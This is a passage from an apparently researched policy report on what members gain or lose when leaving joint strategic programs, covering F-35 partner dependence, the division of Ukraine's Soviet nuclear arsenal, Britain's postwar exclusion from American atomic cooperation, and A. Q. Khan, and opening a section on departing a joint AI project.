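Some defenders of the F-35 program argue that the dependence is mutual, because partner countries make parts for every F-35, including American ones. Turkey's removal is the best test of this argument. By December 2019 the program had found new sources for all 1,005 parts made by Turkish companies, but the new suppliers were not yet producing about 15 important ones fast enough. The Pentagon therefore let Turkish companies keep delivering parts until about 2022, to "avoid disruptions to aircraft deliveries", as an official told the auditors (BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*).

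The United States thus needed Turkish parts for about three years after it had expelled Turkey. But it could replace those parts, whereas Turkey had no substitute for the F-35. The program was also short of parts for other reasons, with monthly shortages rising from 875 in July 2018 to more than 8,000 in July 2019, so it is hard to tell how much damage the change of suppliers did. A partner that withheld its parts to protest an American decision would also delay aircraft for the other partners and perhaps for itself.

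Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, points to the British company BAE Systems, which earned 42 percent of its revenue in the United States in 2023 and 26 percent in Britain. These figures show how closely the two countries' industries are connected, but not that Britain has more leverage, since BAE would lose a large part of its business in a serious dispute.

The partners' future orders may give them more leverage than their factories do. Lockheed Martin expects around 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035, and American taxpayers benefit when foreign sales spread the program's fixed costs over more aircraft. If Washington crippled one ally's fleet, others would have good reason to buy elsewhere. The risk of losing those sales probably deters the United States from cutting off a close ally in an ordinary quarrel. The protection weakens once a country has bought all the aircraft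 it needs.

### Countries that reconsidered

Countries that had not yet ordered the F-35 could reject it most easily. In March 2025 Portugal's defense minister said that the country should consider the unpredictability of American policy when choosing its next fighter. Spain ruled out the F-35 that August in favor of the Eurofighter and FCAS. The FCAS joint fighter project collapsed ten months later.

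Denmark had more reason to worry than most partners, because Trump had repeatedly threatened to seize Greenland from it. One member of its parliament publicly regretted supporting the F-35, according to CP24. But Denmark was already flying the aircraft, and in October 2025 it decided to buy 16 more. A second type of fighter would have required new training, spare parts and maintenance, without making the existing F-35s less dependent on the United States.

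Switzerland's main problem was the price. It is buying the F-35 through the US government as an ordinary customer, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) explained in an opinion for the Swiss government that American law requires such a buyer to "pay the full amount" of the procurement contract. The United States will therefore not absorb a price increase. In December 2025 Switzerland said it would keep the F-35 but buy fewer than the planned 36, to stay within the budget that voters had approved.

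Canada had planned to buy 88 F-35s. On March 14, 2025, Prime Minister Mark Carney asked his defense minister to review the purchase, with an answer due by the end of September, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The estimated cost had risen from C$18 billion to C$27.7 billion (Quinn, *Auditor Criticizes F-35 Costs Amid Carney Review*). The deadline passed without a decision. Fliegerfaust's *Canada F-35 review* reports that in December 2025 the defense department was still comparing alternatives but was also bringing forward C$476 million from later years, partly to make payments under the F-35 memorandum.

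Canada could reduce its order more easily than the figure of 88 suggests. According to a statement in parliamentary proceedings published by openparliament.ca, the country had a memorandum with its allies and no ordinary contract for the whole fleet. The Government of Canada said in an earlier note that it had committed to a first group of 16, with deliveries starting in 2026. But stopping at 16 would leave it with two kinds of fighter. When Canada was considering its options in 2006, Colonel Dave Burt, then responsible for air force requirements, warned that a small mixed fleet would be "extremely expensive".

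## Division of Soviet strategic assets after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left some 30,000 nuclear warheads in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Because it had been a single country rather than a joint program, it had no notice period or agreed rules on who would keep what. Its successor states had to divide weapons, a fleet, a spaceport and missile factories that Moscow had planned as one system. Ukraine had the largest arsenal outside Russia. Like the F-35's foreign buyers, it held equipment that it could not fully use without another country's codes and spare parts. By June 1996, Ukraine had handed over all its warheads.

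### The law on dividing a state's property

The main treaty on the subject is the *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (Centre for International Law, 1983), which a UN conference adopted that year. Under Article 18, when a state dissolves, its land, buildings and other immovable property pass to the successor state where they stand. Movable property connected with the old state's activity in a territory goes to the successor state there. The successors share all other movable property, and any buildings abroad, "in equitable proportions". They share the debts in the same way.

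Missile silos are immovable property, while missiles and warheads are movable. Ukraine could argue that the missiles on its soil were connected with Soviet activity there. Russia could reply that intercontinental missiles had defended the whole Soviet Union, but under Article 18 that would only have entitled each successor to an equitable share. Treating Russia as the original state and the other republics as breakaway territories would not have helped Russia much, because Article 17 also gives breakaway states an equitable share.

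But the convention has never entered into force, so it bound none of the successor states. The conference adopted it by 54 votes to 11, with the United States, Britain and France among the opponents, according to *United Nations Conference on Succession of States in Respect of State Property* (1983). Its rules on property give way to any agreement among the successors. In late 1991 Ukraine's parliament claimed all Soviet assets on Ukrainian territory, but Ukraine also agreed with the other republics to place strategic nuclear weapons under a joint command.

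The republics first tried to divide the Soviet Union's foreign debts and assets. A treaty of December 1991 assigned about 61 percent of both to Russia and 16 percent to Ukraine. This worked badly because most of the new states could not pay and creditors wanted a single debtor. Russia then offered to take over each republic's share of the debt in return for that republic's share of the embassies, gold and other assets abroad, an arrangement that became known as the zero option. Most republics accepted. Ukraine signed such an agreement in December 1994, but its parliament never ratified it. Russia already held the embassies and the Soviet bank's records, so Ukraine had little chance of collecting its share.

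### Nuclear weapons in the three republics

| | Ukraine | Kazakhstan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | 130 SS-19, 46 SS-24 | 104 SS-18 | 81 SS-25 |
| Warheads on those missiles | 1,240 | 1,040 | 81 |
| Strategic bombers | 44 | 40 | None |

The Ukrainian figures come from Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*. Each SS-19 carried six warheads and each SS-24 carried ten. Estimates of Ukraine's total vary because sources put the number of bomber weapons anywhere from about 400 to more than 1,000. Ukraine also had nearly 2,900 tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on or near a battlefield.

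Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their nuclear weapons with less argument than Ukraine. Mariana Budjeryn, who wrote *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), a history of Ukraine's disarmament, thinks each republic's attitude depended heavily on its relations with Russia. Ukraine was already arguing with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet.

### Who guarded the weapons and who could launch them

Ukrainian troops guarded the warheads. Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, writes in *Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025) that Ukrainian officials told the Americans this in 1993 and retired Russian officers later confirmed it to him. Budjeryn's book had described the central storage sites as under Moscow's authority. She accepted his correction after finding support for it in a Ukrainian general's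 memoir.

Ukraine could not launch the missiles. In December 1991 the four states with strategic weapons agreed that their leaders would decide together on any nuclear strike, using a special telephone line. But the power to order a launch rested with Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency. The official history of the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency, quoted by the Cato Institute, also states that launch authority stayed in Moscow.

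Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted at least to be able to stop a launch from Ukrainian soil, since Ukraine would suffer the retaliation. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that made missile guidance systems, told him that engineers could not add a "blocking button" without Russia's cooperation. Kravchuk instead shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine and was not to carry out any Russian launch order without it. This arrangement depended on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, because nothing technical would have stopped him from obeying Moscow, and no crisis ever tested it.

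Russia worried more about the tactical weapons, because some may have lacked coded locks. Kravchuk suspended their removal in February 1992, saying that Ukraine could not verify that Russia was destroying them. Russian officials warned that they might destroy the remaining weapons where they were. In April Kravchuk and Yeltsin agreed that Ukrainians could observe the destruction, and by May Russia had all the tactical weapons.

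### What Ukraine would have needed to keep them

By various estimates, Ukraine would have needed 6 to 18 months to gain control of the strategic weapons. Senior Russian officers told Time magazine that Ukraine was trying to break the codes and would need 6 to 12 months, but they had an interest in making Ukraine look dangerous.

The bombers' cruise missiles were probably the easiest for Ukraine to take over. Crews stored them about a mile from the runways, and Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, dismissed their coded locks as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". The SS-24s would have been less useful. Ukraine had built them itself, but their minimum range of 2,700 kilometers meant they could not hit European Russia. The SS-19s could probably have reached Moscow, but their propellant was toxic and corrosive, and their service life was due to end in 1998.

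Ukraine would have found it much harder to keep a nuclear force for decades than to seize one. The warheads would have expired within five to ten years. Ukraine mined uranium and had excellent missile engineers, but it could not enrich uranium, extract plutonium from spent fuel or manufacture warheads. It would also have needed satellites to warn of an attack and to supply mapping data for aiming the missiles. In 1993 its space agency estimated that a new guidance system, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected to spend another $400 million to $500 million a year on reprocessing material from old warheads.

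Other countries might also have punished Ukraine for keeping the weapons. Ukraine bought its reactor fuel from Russia, and nuclear power provided about 30 percent of its energy. But Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that Ukraine started with more expertise and equipment than India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which built nuclear weapons. Ukraine could probably have done the same if its leaders had been willing to accept years of hardship and isolation.

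### From Lisbon to Budapest, 1992 to 1994

Ukraine had originally promised to give up the weapons without asking for anything in return. In July 1990 its parliament declared that Ukraine intended to become a non-nuclear state. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had made nuclear technology unpopular, and Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who drafted the promise, thought Ukraine could never be fully independent with a nuclear force tied to Russia's. In December 1991 Ukraine agreed to remove all strategic weapons by the end of 1994.

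The disputes over Crimea and the fleet made Ukrainian leaders more cautious. In April 1992 parliament demanded security guarantees for the first time. On May 23 Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made the four successor states parties to START, the 1991 Soviet-American treaty on reducing strategic weapons. The protocol also required Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".

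The protocol raised Ukraine's standing but did not settle who owned the weapons. Ukraine's foreign ministry claimed that Ukraine, as an equal successor to the Soviet Union, owned them as its share of Soviet property. Russia replied that the NPT recognized only five nuclear powers and had no category for a temporary owner. The Americans tried to avoid the question of ownership but agreed that Ukraine was entitled to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads.

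In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START with so many conditions that Russia and the United States refused to accept the ratification. Parliament agreed to eliminate only 36 percent of the missiles and 42 percent of the warheads unless Ukraine received security guarantees and compensation. That would have left about 113 missiles in place. Pifer wondered whether the president and parliament were playing "good cop" and "bad cop". He asked a former senior official about this in 2019, but the official avoided the question. Whether or not they planned it, Kravchuk could truthfully tell the Americans that parliament would reject a deal that offered Ukraine less. Putnam expected domestic division to help a negotiator in this way.

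The United States joined the talks more directly after Kravchuk and Yeltsin failed to settle the matter in September 1993. On January 14, 1994, the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine would send its strategic warheads to Russia, and Russia would return the value of their uranium as fuel for Ukrainian power stations, minus the cost of converting it. The two countries would make the exchange in stages, which limited how much either could lose if the other stopped. Within ten months, Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads, and Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States promised money to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers.

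Ukraine joined the NPT at a summit in Budapest in December 1994. At the summit, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. These assurances fell short of a guarantee because none of the signatories promised to defend Ukraine. They promised to consult if questions arose about the commitments, but the memorandum set no penalty for breaking them.

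Ukraine gained something by delaying. Under the 1991 agreements it would have lost the weapons by the end of 1994 without compensation. By bargaining, it obtained reactor fuel, American money and written assurances. It also avoided paying to destroy missiles it could not afford to maintain. But the benefits that could be delivered at once proved far more reliable than the promises about Russia's future behavior.

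### A deterrent or a bargaining asset?

Some people thought Ukraine should have held out for more than compensation. Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons because it could not defeat Russia in a conventional war and no other country would protect it. He calculated that if a surprise Russian attack destroyed 90 percent of Ukraine's missiles, the rest would still carry 128 warheads. If only 13 of those warheads reached Russian cities, they would devastate Russia.

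This calculation assumes that Ukraine could launch the missiles and includes 50 warheads on SS-24s, which could not have hit European Russia. A tenth of the 78 warheads on the surviving SS-19s would be about eight. Eight warheads might still have deterred Russia, but only until the missiles wore out. Mearsheimer expected Ukraine to develop its own command system, and his argument is stronger for the force Ukraine might have built than for the one it had in 1993.

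Miller (1993) argued the opposite in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He took seriously the claims that Ukrainian nuclear weapons would keep the peace and protect Ukraine from Russia, but did not accept them. Opponents of a Ukrainian deterrent feared, among other things, that Russia would attack before the force was ready. Mearsheimer replied that Russia could never be sure of destroying every warhead. When an organization gave translations of both articles to Ukraine's parliament, members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

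Sinovets and Budjeryn found little sign that Ukraine's leaders planned to build a deterrent. Kravchuk used Ukraine's claim to own the weapons to ask for guarantees and compensation. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the members of parliament most reluctant to disarm, wanted to keep the SS-24s for the rest of their service life, mainly to gain time. Only one prominent politician, the former missile commander Volodymyr Tolubko, openly argued for deterrence. He wanted to run the weapons jointly with Russia and seemed more worried about the United States than about Russia. Ukraine's general staff never received orders to study how to gain control of the weapons.

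The nuclear weapons in Ukraine were useful to it mostly for bargaining, and their value came largely from other countries' fears. The United States badly wanted to prevent a new nuclear state and could not be certain that Ukraine was bluffing. Fuel and money were small concessions by comparison. But the weapons were losing value because they were getting older and more dangerous to store. Kravchuk warned that Ukraine could become "a hostage of its own missiles". Waiting until 1998 for a better offer would have gained Ukraine little if the SS-19s had started to leak by then.

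Mearsheimer wrongly predicted that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons, but his warning about Russia looked much stronger after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. By late 2014, 49 percent of Ukrainians wanted nuclear weapons again, compared with a previous high of 33 percent in 1994. Budjeryn still thinks disarmament was right for both Ukraine and the rest of the world, according to a review in Current (2023). She argues that a Ukraine that had kept the weapons would differ from today's Ukraine in other ways too. Pifer's list of what it would have lost in the 1990s includes Western aid, support for international loans and a partnership with NATO.

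Keeping its nuclear weapons would have created problems for Ukraine, but nobody could know in 1994 whether those problems would have been worse than the war. AFSA's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* reports that most outside experts do not fully support the view that Ukraine should have kept them. Pifer concedes that the decision might have been different if Ukraine's leaders had seriously expected an invasion.

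### The Black Sea Fleet

Location did less to settle who controlled the Black Sea Fleet than who controlled the missile silos, because ships can sail away. The fleet's main base was at Sevastopol, in Crimea. In April 1992, the presidents of Russia and Ukraine each claimed the whole fleet. Most of the missile troops in Ukraine eventually swore loyalty to Ukraine, but many of the fleet's sailors sided with Russia. On the night of April 7, crews loyal to Russia blockaded the base that Ukraine had chosen as its naval headquarters.

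Russia and Ukraine agreed on how to divide the Black Sea Fleet in May 1997. They split the ships equally in principle, but Russia bought back most of Ukraine's half by canceling some of Ukraine's debt, and ended up with about 82 percent of the fleet. Ukraine kept legal ownership of the land in Sevastopol and leased the main bases to Russia for 20 years at about $98 million a year, which also went toward the debt. The ports were on Ukrainian territory, but more of the crews were loyal to Russia, and Ukraine owed Russia money. The lease left thousands of Russian sailors and marines in Crimea, which made it easier for Russia to seize the peninsula in 2014.

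### The bombers

Aircraft are even easier to move. In February 1992 six Su-24 bombers left a Ukrainian base for what their crews described as a training exercise in Belarus. They flew on to Russia and never came back.

The 44 strategic bombers stayed in Ukraine, where they were of little use without nuclear weapons. Ukraine had 19 Tu-160s, the most modern type, while Russia had only a handful. In 1999 Ukraine agreed to give Russia eight Tu-160s, three older Tu-95s and about 575 cruise missiles in exchange for the cancellation of $285 million of Ukraine's gas debt. Ukraine scrapped most of the remaining bombers with American money. Ukraine's ownership of the bombers was secure enough for it to sell them, and the United States, which had refused to treat the warheads as Ukrainian, did not object. But Ukraine had few possible buyers and owed money to Russia, the most obvious one, so it could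 not ask for much more than the aircraft were worth to Russia.

### Baikonur

The Baikonur spaceport fits the convention's rule on immovable property better than any other Soviet asset. It was in Kazakhstan, so Kazakhstan received it. But Russia made the rockets, employed the people who knew how to launch them, and had no other site for crewed flights, including later ones to the International Space Station.

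In 1994 Kazakhstan leased the Baikonur launch site to Russia for $115 million a year, and the two countries later extended the lease to 2050. Each could have harmed the other by refusing, like the printer and publisher in Klein and colleagues' example. Without a deal, Kazakhstan would have had no rockets for its launch pads, and Russia would have lacked suitable pads. Russia has since built another spaceport, Vostochny, on its own territory. This reduces Kazakhstan's leverage, although Russia still launches its crews from Baikonur.

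### The Yuzhmash missile works

Ukraine also kept Yuzhmash, a missile factory in Dnipropetrovsk, now Dnipro. Together with its design bureau and other Ukrainian plants, Yuzhmash had produced about 70 percent of the Soviet Union's land-based strategic missiles. Russia depended on Yuzhmash's engineers to service the SS-18s, the largest missiles in the Russian arsenal. In 1992 the bureau's chief designer suggested that Ukraine could use this work to make Russia maintain the warheads in Ukraine. Sinovets and Budjeryn think the two countries might have settled their maintenance disputes this way.

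Ukraine also depended on Russia, because its missile manufacturer Yuzhmash needed Russian orders. In January 1992 Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, proposed pressuring Ukraine over the Black Sea Fleet by threatening to end all military purchases from it. Yuzhmash had no other customer for intercontinental missiles, and Russia could design new ones at home.

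Polina Sinovets argues in her exchange with Pifer and colleagues that Russia used START II, a treaty it signed with the United States in January 1993, to escape this dependence. The treaty would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which were Yuzhmash's specialty. This may have appealed to Russia, but the United States also wanted the ban because it considered those missiles the most threatening in the Russian arsenal. The treaty never took effect, and Russia kept its SS-18s for decades.

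Yuzhmash turned to space rockets. In 1995 its design bureau sold Russia the technical documents for an unfinished missile called Universal, which Russia developed into the Topol-M. The sale brought in money when Ukraine needed it, but also helped Russia build a replacement for Ukrainian missiles. When Ukraine banned military cooperation with Russia in 2014, Russia was already producing newer missiles at its own factories and could find other engineers to maintain the old ones.

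## Britain's exclusion from the American atomic program, 1946 to 1958

British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress made it illegal to share the results with them. Britain had no bombs and no factories to make them, but it had several dozen people who had worked on the American bombs. Ukraine would later be in nearly the opposite position, with inherited Soviet missiles that it could not launch. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 and regained American cooperation in 1958.

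### How Britain joined the Manhattan Project

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than other scientists had assumed. By July 1941 a government committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. According to Fakley's *The British Mission* (1983), American scientists received the committee's reports and reached similar conclusions that November.

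Britain did not use its early lead to get good terms. In August 1941 American officials offered to combine the two projects, and the British did not reply. A year later Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and proposed closer cooperation. By then the U.S. Army had taken over the American effort, the Manhattan Project, and its security rules soon stopped most of the exchange of information. Britain considered building a bomb alone but concluded that it could not finish in time to affect the war in Europe, so it had no useful alternative when Churchill asked President Franklin Roosevelt to resume cooperation.

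Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943. It gave each country a veto over the other's use of the bomb against anyone else and over sharing information with outsiders (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). In return, Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. Scientists working on the same research problem could share all their information. But officials would arrange exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case, and only as far as the exchanges helped finish the bomb quickly.

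Fakley writes that the scale of the American project staggered the British. Its estimated cost had already passed $1 billion, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, decided that Britain should give up any wartime project at home and send its people to America.

### What the British mission saw

Nineteen members of the British mission worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. They joined existing groups instead of forming their own, and six became heads of joint groups. One was William Penney, a mathematician who worked on explosives and blast damage. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) quotes a laboratory historian who thinks the mission mattered more than its size suggests. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, praised the mission's work but said the United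 States could have managed without it.

About 35 more British scientists worked at Berkeley on one method of isotope separation, which isolates the rare form of uranium that a bomb can use. Others advised on a second method, gaseous diffusion, but had left by the fall of 1944. Another British physicist, John Cockcroft, led a joint laboratory in Montreal that designed reactors.

The Los Alamos groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy had no British members. Because of this and the Quebec rule on large plants, British scientists learned a great deal about the bomb but much less about how to make its fissile material.

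### Why the wartime promises did not hold

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". This was a stronger promise than the Quebec Agreement, but it was only a note of a conversation. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it with a naval aide's papers, thinking that "tube alloys", the British code name for atomic work, had to do with guns.

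Neither document bound Congress. Both were secret agreements between leaders, made without Senate approval. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) shows that the Quebec Agreement took effect on signature, and it cites no British government edition from before 1954. A president can make such an agreement without a vote, but Congress can override it by passing a law.

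In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum for the U.S. State Department, describes how they soon disagreed about what this meant. Prime Minister Clement Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project, so it had earned help with its peacetime one. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that he had never agreed to help build a plutonium plant. American officials also worried about putting such a plant in a country so exposed to attack, and they pointed out that the UN Charter might require the governments to register a new agreement, which could disrupt talks on international control of atomic energy.

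Attlee had a fair moral case but little power to enforce it, because Britain had contributed before the two countries settled peacetime terms. Its position was much like that of the printer in Klein and colleagues' example, who installs a press before the publisher renegotiates the price.

Congress then settled the matter with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The law restricted atomic information and made no exception for allies. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill, proposed in late 1945, was freer and less secretive than the Army's plan, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), an essay on nuclear history. In early March 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, police in London arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, for spying for the Soviet Union. Yet the most bitter argument, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*,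 was about whether civilians or soldiers should control the weapons.

British scientists still in the United States lost access even to reports they had written. The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left Los Alamos in April 1947. Britain also lost any prospect of learning how the American plutonium and uranium plants worked, the knowledge it most needed.

### Uranium as a bargaining chip

Britain still had a claim to uranium that the Americans wanted. During the war the two countries had jointly bought up most of the world's known uranium, including the output of the richest mine, in the Belgian Congo. All the Congo ore had gone to the United States, but in July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new ore equally. Britain had no reactors to use it in, so its stocks grew while the American program ran short.

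This led the United States to resume negotiations in late 1947. Under an arrangement of January 1948, the Americans got most of the available uranium ore, and the two sides named nine areas in which they would exchange information. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over American use of the bomb.

The deal looks poor for Britain, which delivered the ore but could receive information only as later agreement and American law allowed. Arneson concedes that the United States shared less than Britain wanted and attributes this to the McMahon Act. Britain might have got more by holding on to the ore, but it relied on American loans. *Atomic Shield*, the official American history by Hewlett and Duncan, covers further talks in the fall of 1949. They failed in 1950, the year Klaus Fuchs, a former member of the British mission, confessed to spying for the Soviet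 Union.

### What Britain took home

Britain's main asset was its scientists. Penney took charge of armament research for the Ministry of Supply, Cockcroft ran the new atomic research center at Harwell, and Fuchs worked there too until his arrest. The scientists who had been at Los Alamos wrote down what they knew of the wartime bomb, which gave Britain a design to start from. In November 1946 Penney sent Lord Portal, who ran the production program, a plan for a weapons section, including its staff and buildings. He typed it himself to keep it secret.

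The largest gap in British knowledge was in plutonium production. The British scientists who had worked in the United States wanted a plutonium bomb, but none of them knew how to design a production reactor or extract the metal. The Montreal team had some of this knowledge, having designed pilot reactors and done some work on extraction. In 1946 Portal heard a rumor that the American reactors were in serious trouble, and Groves advised him not to build one. Portal had to judge both without the operating records, which would have shown what had gone wrong.

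Britain was better informed about isotope separation because its scientists had pioneered gaseous diffusion. Even so, its plant did not begin producing highly enriched uranium until 1954, two years after the first British nuclear test.

### The British bomb

In December 1945 ministers approved a plutonium plant at an estimated cost of £20 million. This was about $80 million at the exchange rate of the time, or 4 percent of the nearly $2 billion spent on the Manhattan Project. The comparison makes the British effort look cheaper than it was, because the estimate covered one small plant while the American total covered several production methods. A gaseous diffusion plant would have cost another £30 million to £40 million.

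On January 8, 1947, a small committee of ministers decided that Britain would build its own atomic bomb. Attlee later explained that NATO did not yet exist and the United States might have withdrawn into isolation again. A few months before the decision, Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had said he did not want any successor to be "talked at" by an American secretary of state as he had been.

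Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952, more than seven years after the first American test. The work had taken five years and nine months from the ministers' decision, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project took once the Army was in charge.

Britain could not quickly turn one successful test into an arsenal. The Royal Air Force received its first bomb, a Blue Danube, in November 1953. *First Waltz*, a study of the weapon, describes the early examples as hand-crafted prototypes that Britain deployed first and tested later. In 1946 the military chiefs had estimated that they would need 200 bombs by 1957, but in 1956 they had 14.

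### The hydrogen bomb and the 1958 agreement

Britain had hoped that a successful test would persuade the Americans to share again. But in November 1952, a month after the British test, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Britain had little to trade because its technology had only reached the level of American technology in 1945.

In July 1954 the British cabinet decided to develop a hydrogen bomb too. This was a better test of what Britain could do alone, since wartime experience helped much less. Britain's first fully successful test came a little over three years later, in November 1957. That was five years after the American one, a shorter gap than for the atomic bomb.

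In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city, and the Eisenhower administration now wanted its allies' scientists to pool their efforts. Later that month President Dwight Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. He made this promise before Britain's hydrogen bomb test in November, which suggests that Sputnik did more than the test to change his mind.

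Britain's own program mattered more in Congress. The 1958 amendment allowed the fullest exchange only with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and Britain was the only ally that clearly qualified. Sharing with a country that already had the bomb gave away less, and the United States could learn something in return. Fakley reports that when the two sides compared their work, they found they had developed remarkably similar technology in the 11 years apart. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize", on July 3, 1958.

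### Dependence after 1958

The agreement let the two countries exchange nuclear materials and technology as well as information, and Britain soon relied on American equipment. Because it was short of bombs, Britain had already begun to arm some of its bombers with American bombs, which stayed in American custody. It also planned to buy an American missile, Skybolt, to keep its bombers useful for longer. In 1962 the United States canceled Skybolt because it no longer needed the missile, which left Britain without a replacement. After an emergency meeting between Macmillan and President John F. Kennedy, Britain obtained the submarine-launched Polaris missile.

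The Skybolt decision nearly left Britain without a modern way to deliver its weapons, although it was not aimed at Britain. Britain tested its warheads in Nevada from 1962 and had to stop when the United States stopped testing in 1992. Britain got better weapons than it could have afforded alone, and Fakley, who worked for the British defense ministry, reports that those involved thought the arrangement served both countries. But it also meant that American budget decisions could upset British plans.

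### A. Q. Khan and URENCO

Scientists whom both governments had assigned to the project brought their knowledge home to Britain. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan gave Pakistan a similar head start without any government's permission. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist trained in the Netherlands and Belgium, worked for a Dutch contractor of URENCO, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had created to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

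Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan, noticed that Khan kept asking for more information, and he saw sensitive material at Khan's home. Veerman reported this, but his warning was ignored and he lost his job. Khan returned to Pakistan with centrifuge knowledge, and in July 1976 the country founded the enrichment laboratory that was later named after him.

None of URENCO's three member states withdrew, and the company lost no equipment. It still enriches uranium. An exit clause would have been useless against Khan, because such clauses bind governments and he did not work for a member government. The centrifuge had reached the West in a similar way. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had worked on it in Soviet detention after the war and recreated it from memory after his return in 1956.

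The British veterans of Los Alamos understood the bomb but not how to produce its fissile material. A. Q. Khan had roughly the production knowledge they lacked, but Pakistan still had to learn to make a weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's own work.

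### What people and documents can carry

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that copying an atomic bomb is hard because it depends on skill that people cannot fully put into writing, which sociologists call tacit knowledge. Britain set out to copy the wartime American design, met many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different weapon. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from Fuchs but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken.

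That comparison is also a problem for their argument. The Soviet Union had papers from the American program but not the people who had worked on it. Britain had both, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years earlier. If experience had been the main obstacle, Britain should have finished first. Stalin gave the work top priority, whereas Britain was so short of coal in early 1947 that factories stopped production. Money and priority probably explain more of Britain's delay than missing skills do.

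Better evidence for tacit knowledge comes from inside the United States. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and its first two tests failed. But Dennis notes that its designers were also trying unfamiliar ideas, so inexperience was not the only cause. He concludes only that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not necessarily stop.

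More than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs, and less than 10 percent on developing and making the weapons. British scientists had learned most about the weapons work. Because they knew which approaches had worked, they saved Britain years of research and probably some expensive mistakes, but Britain still had to pay for its own reactors, separation plants and trained workforce.

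## What a departing member could take from a joint AI project

British scientists came home from the American atomic program with knowledge but no bomb. A state that left a joint AI project might be able to take the finished product, because a trained model is a file it can copy. The state would still need chips and engineers to use the copy, which newer models would start to outperform within months.

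### Joint state projects in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, no group of states appeared to be jointly training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) came closest. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on December 2, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The seven states plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.

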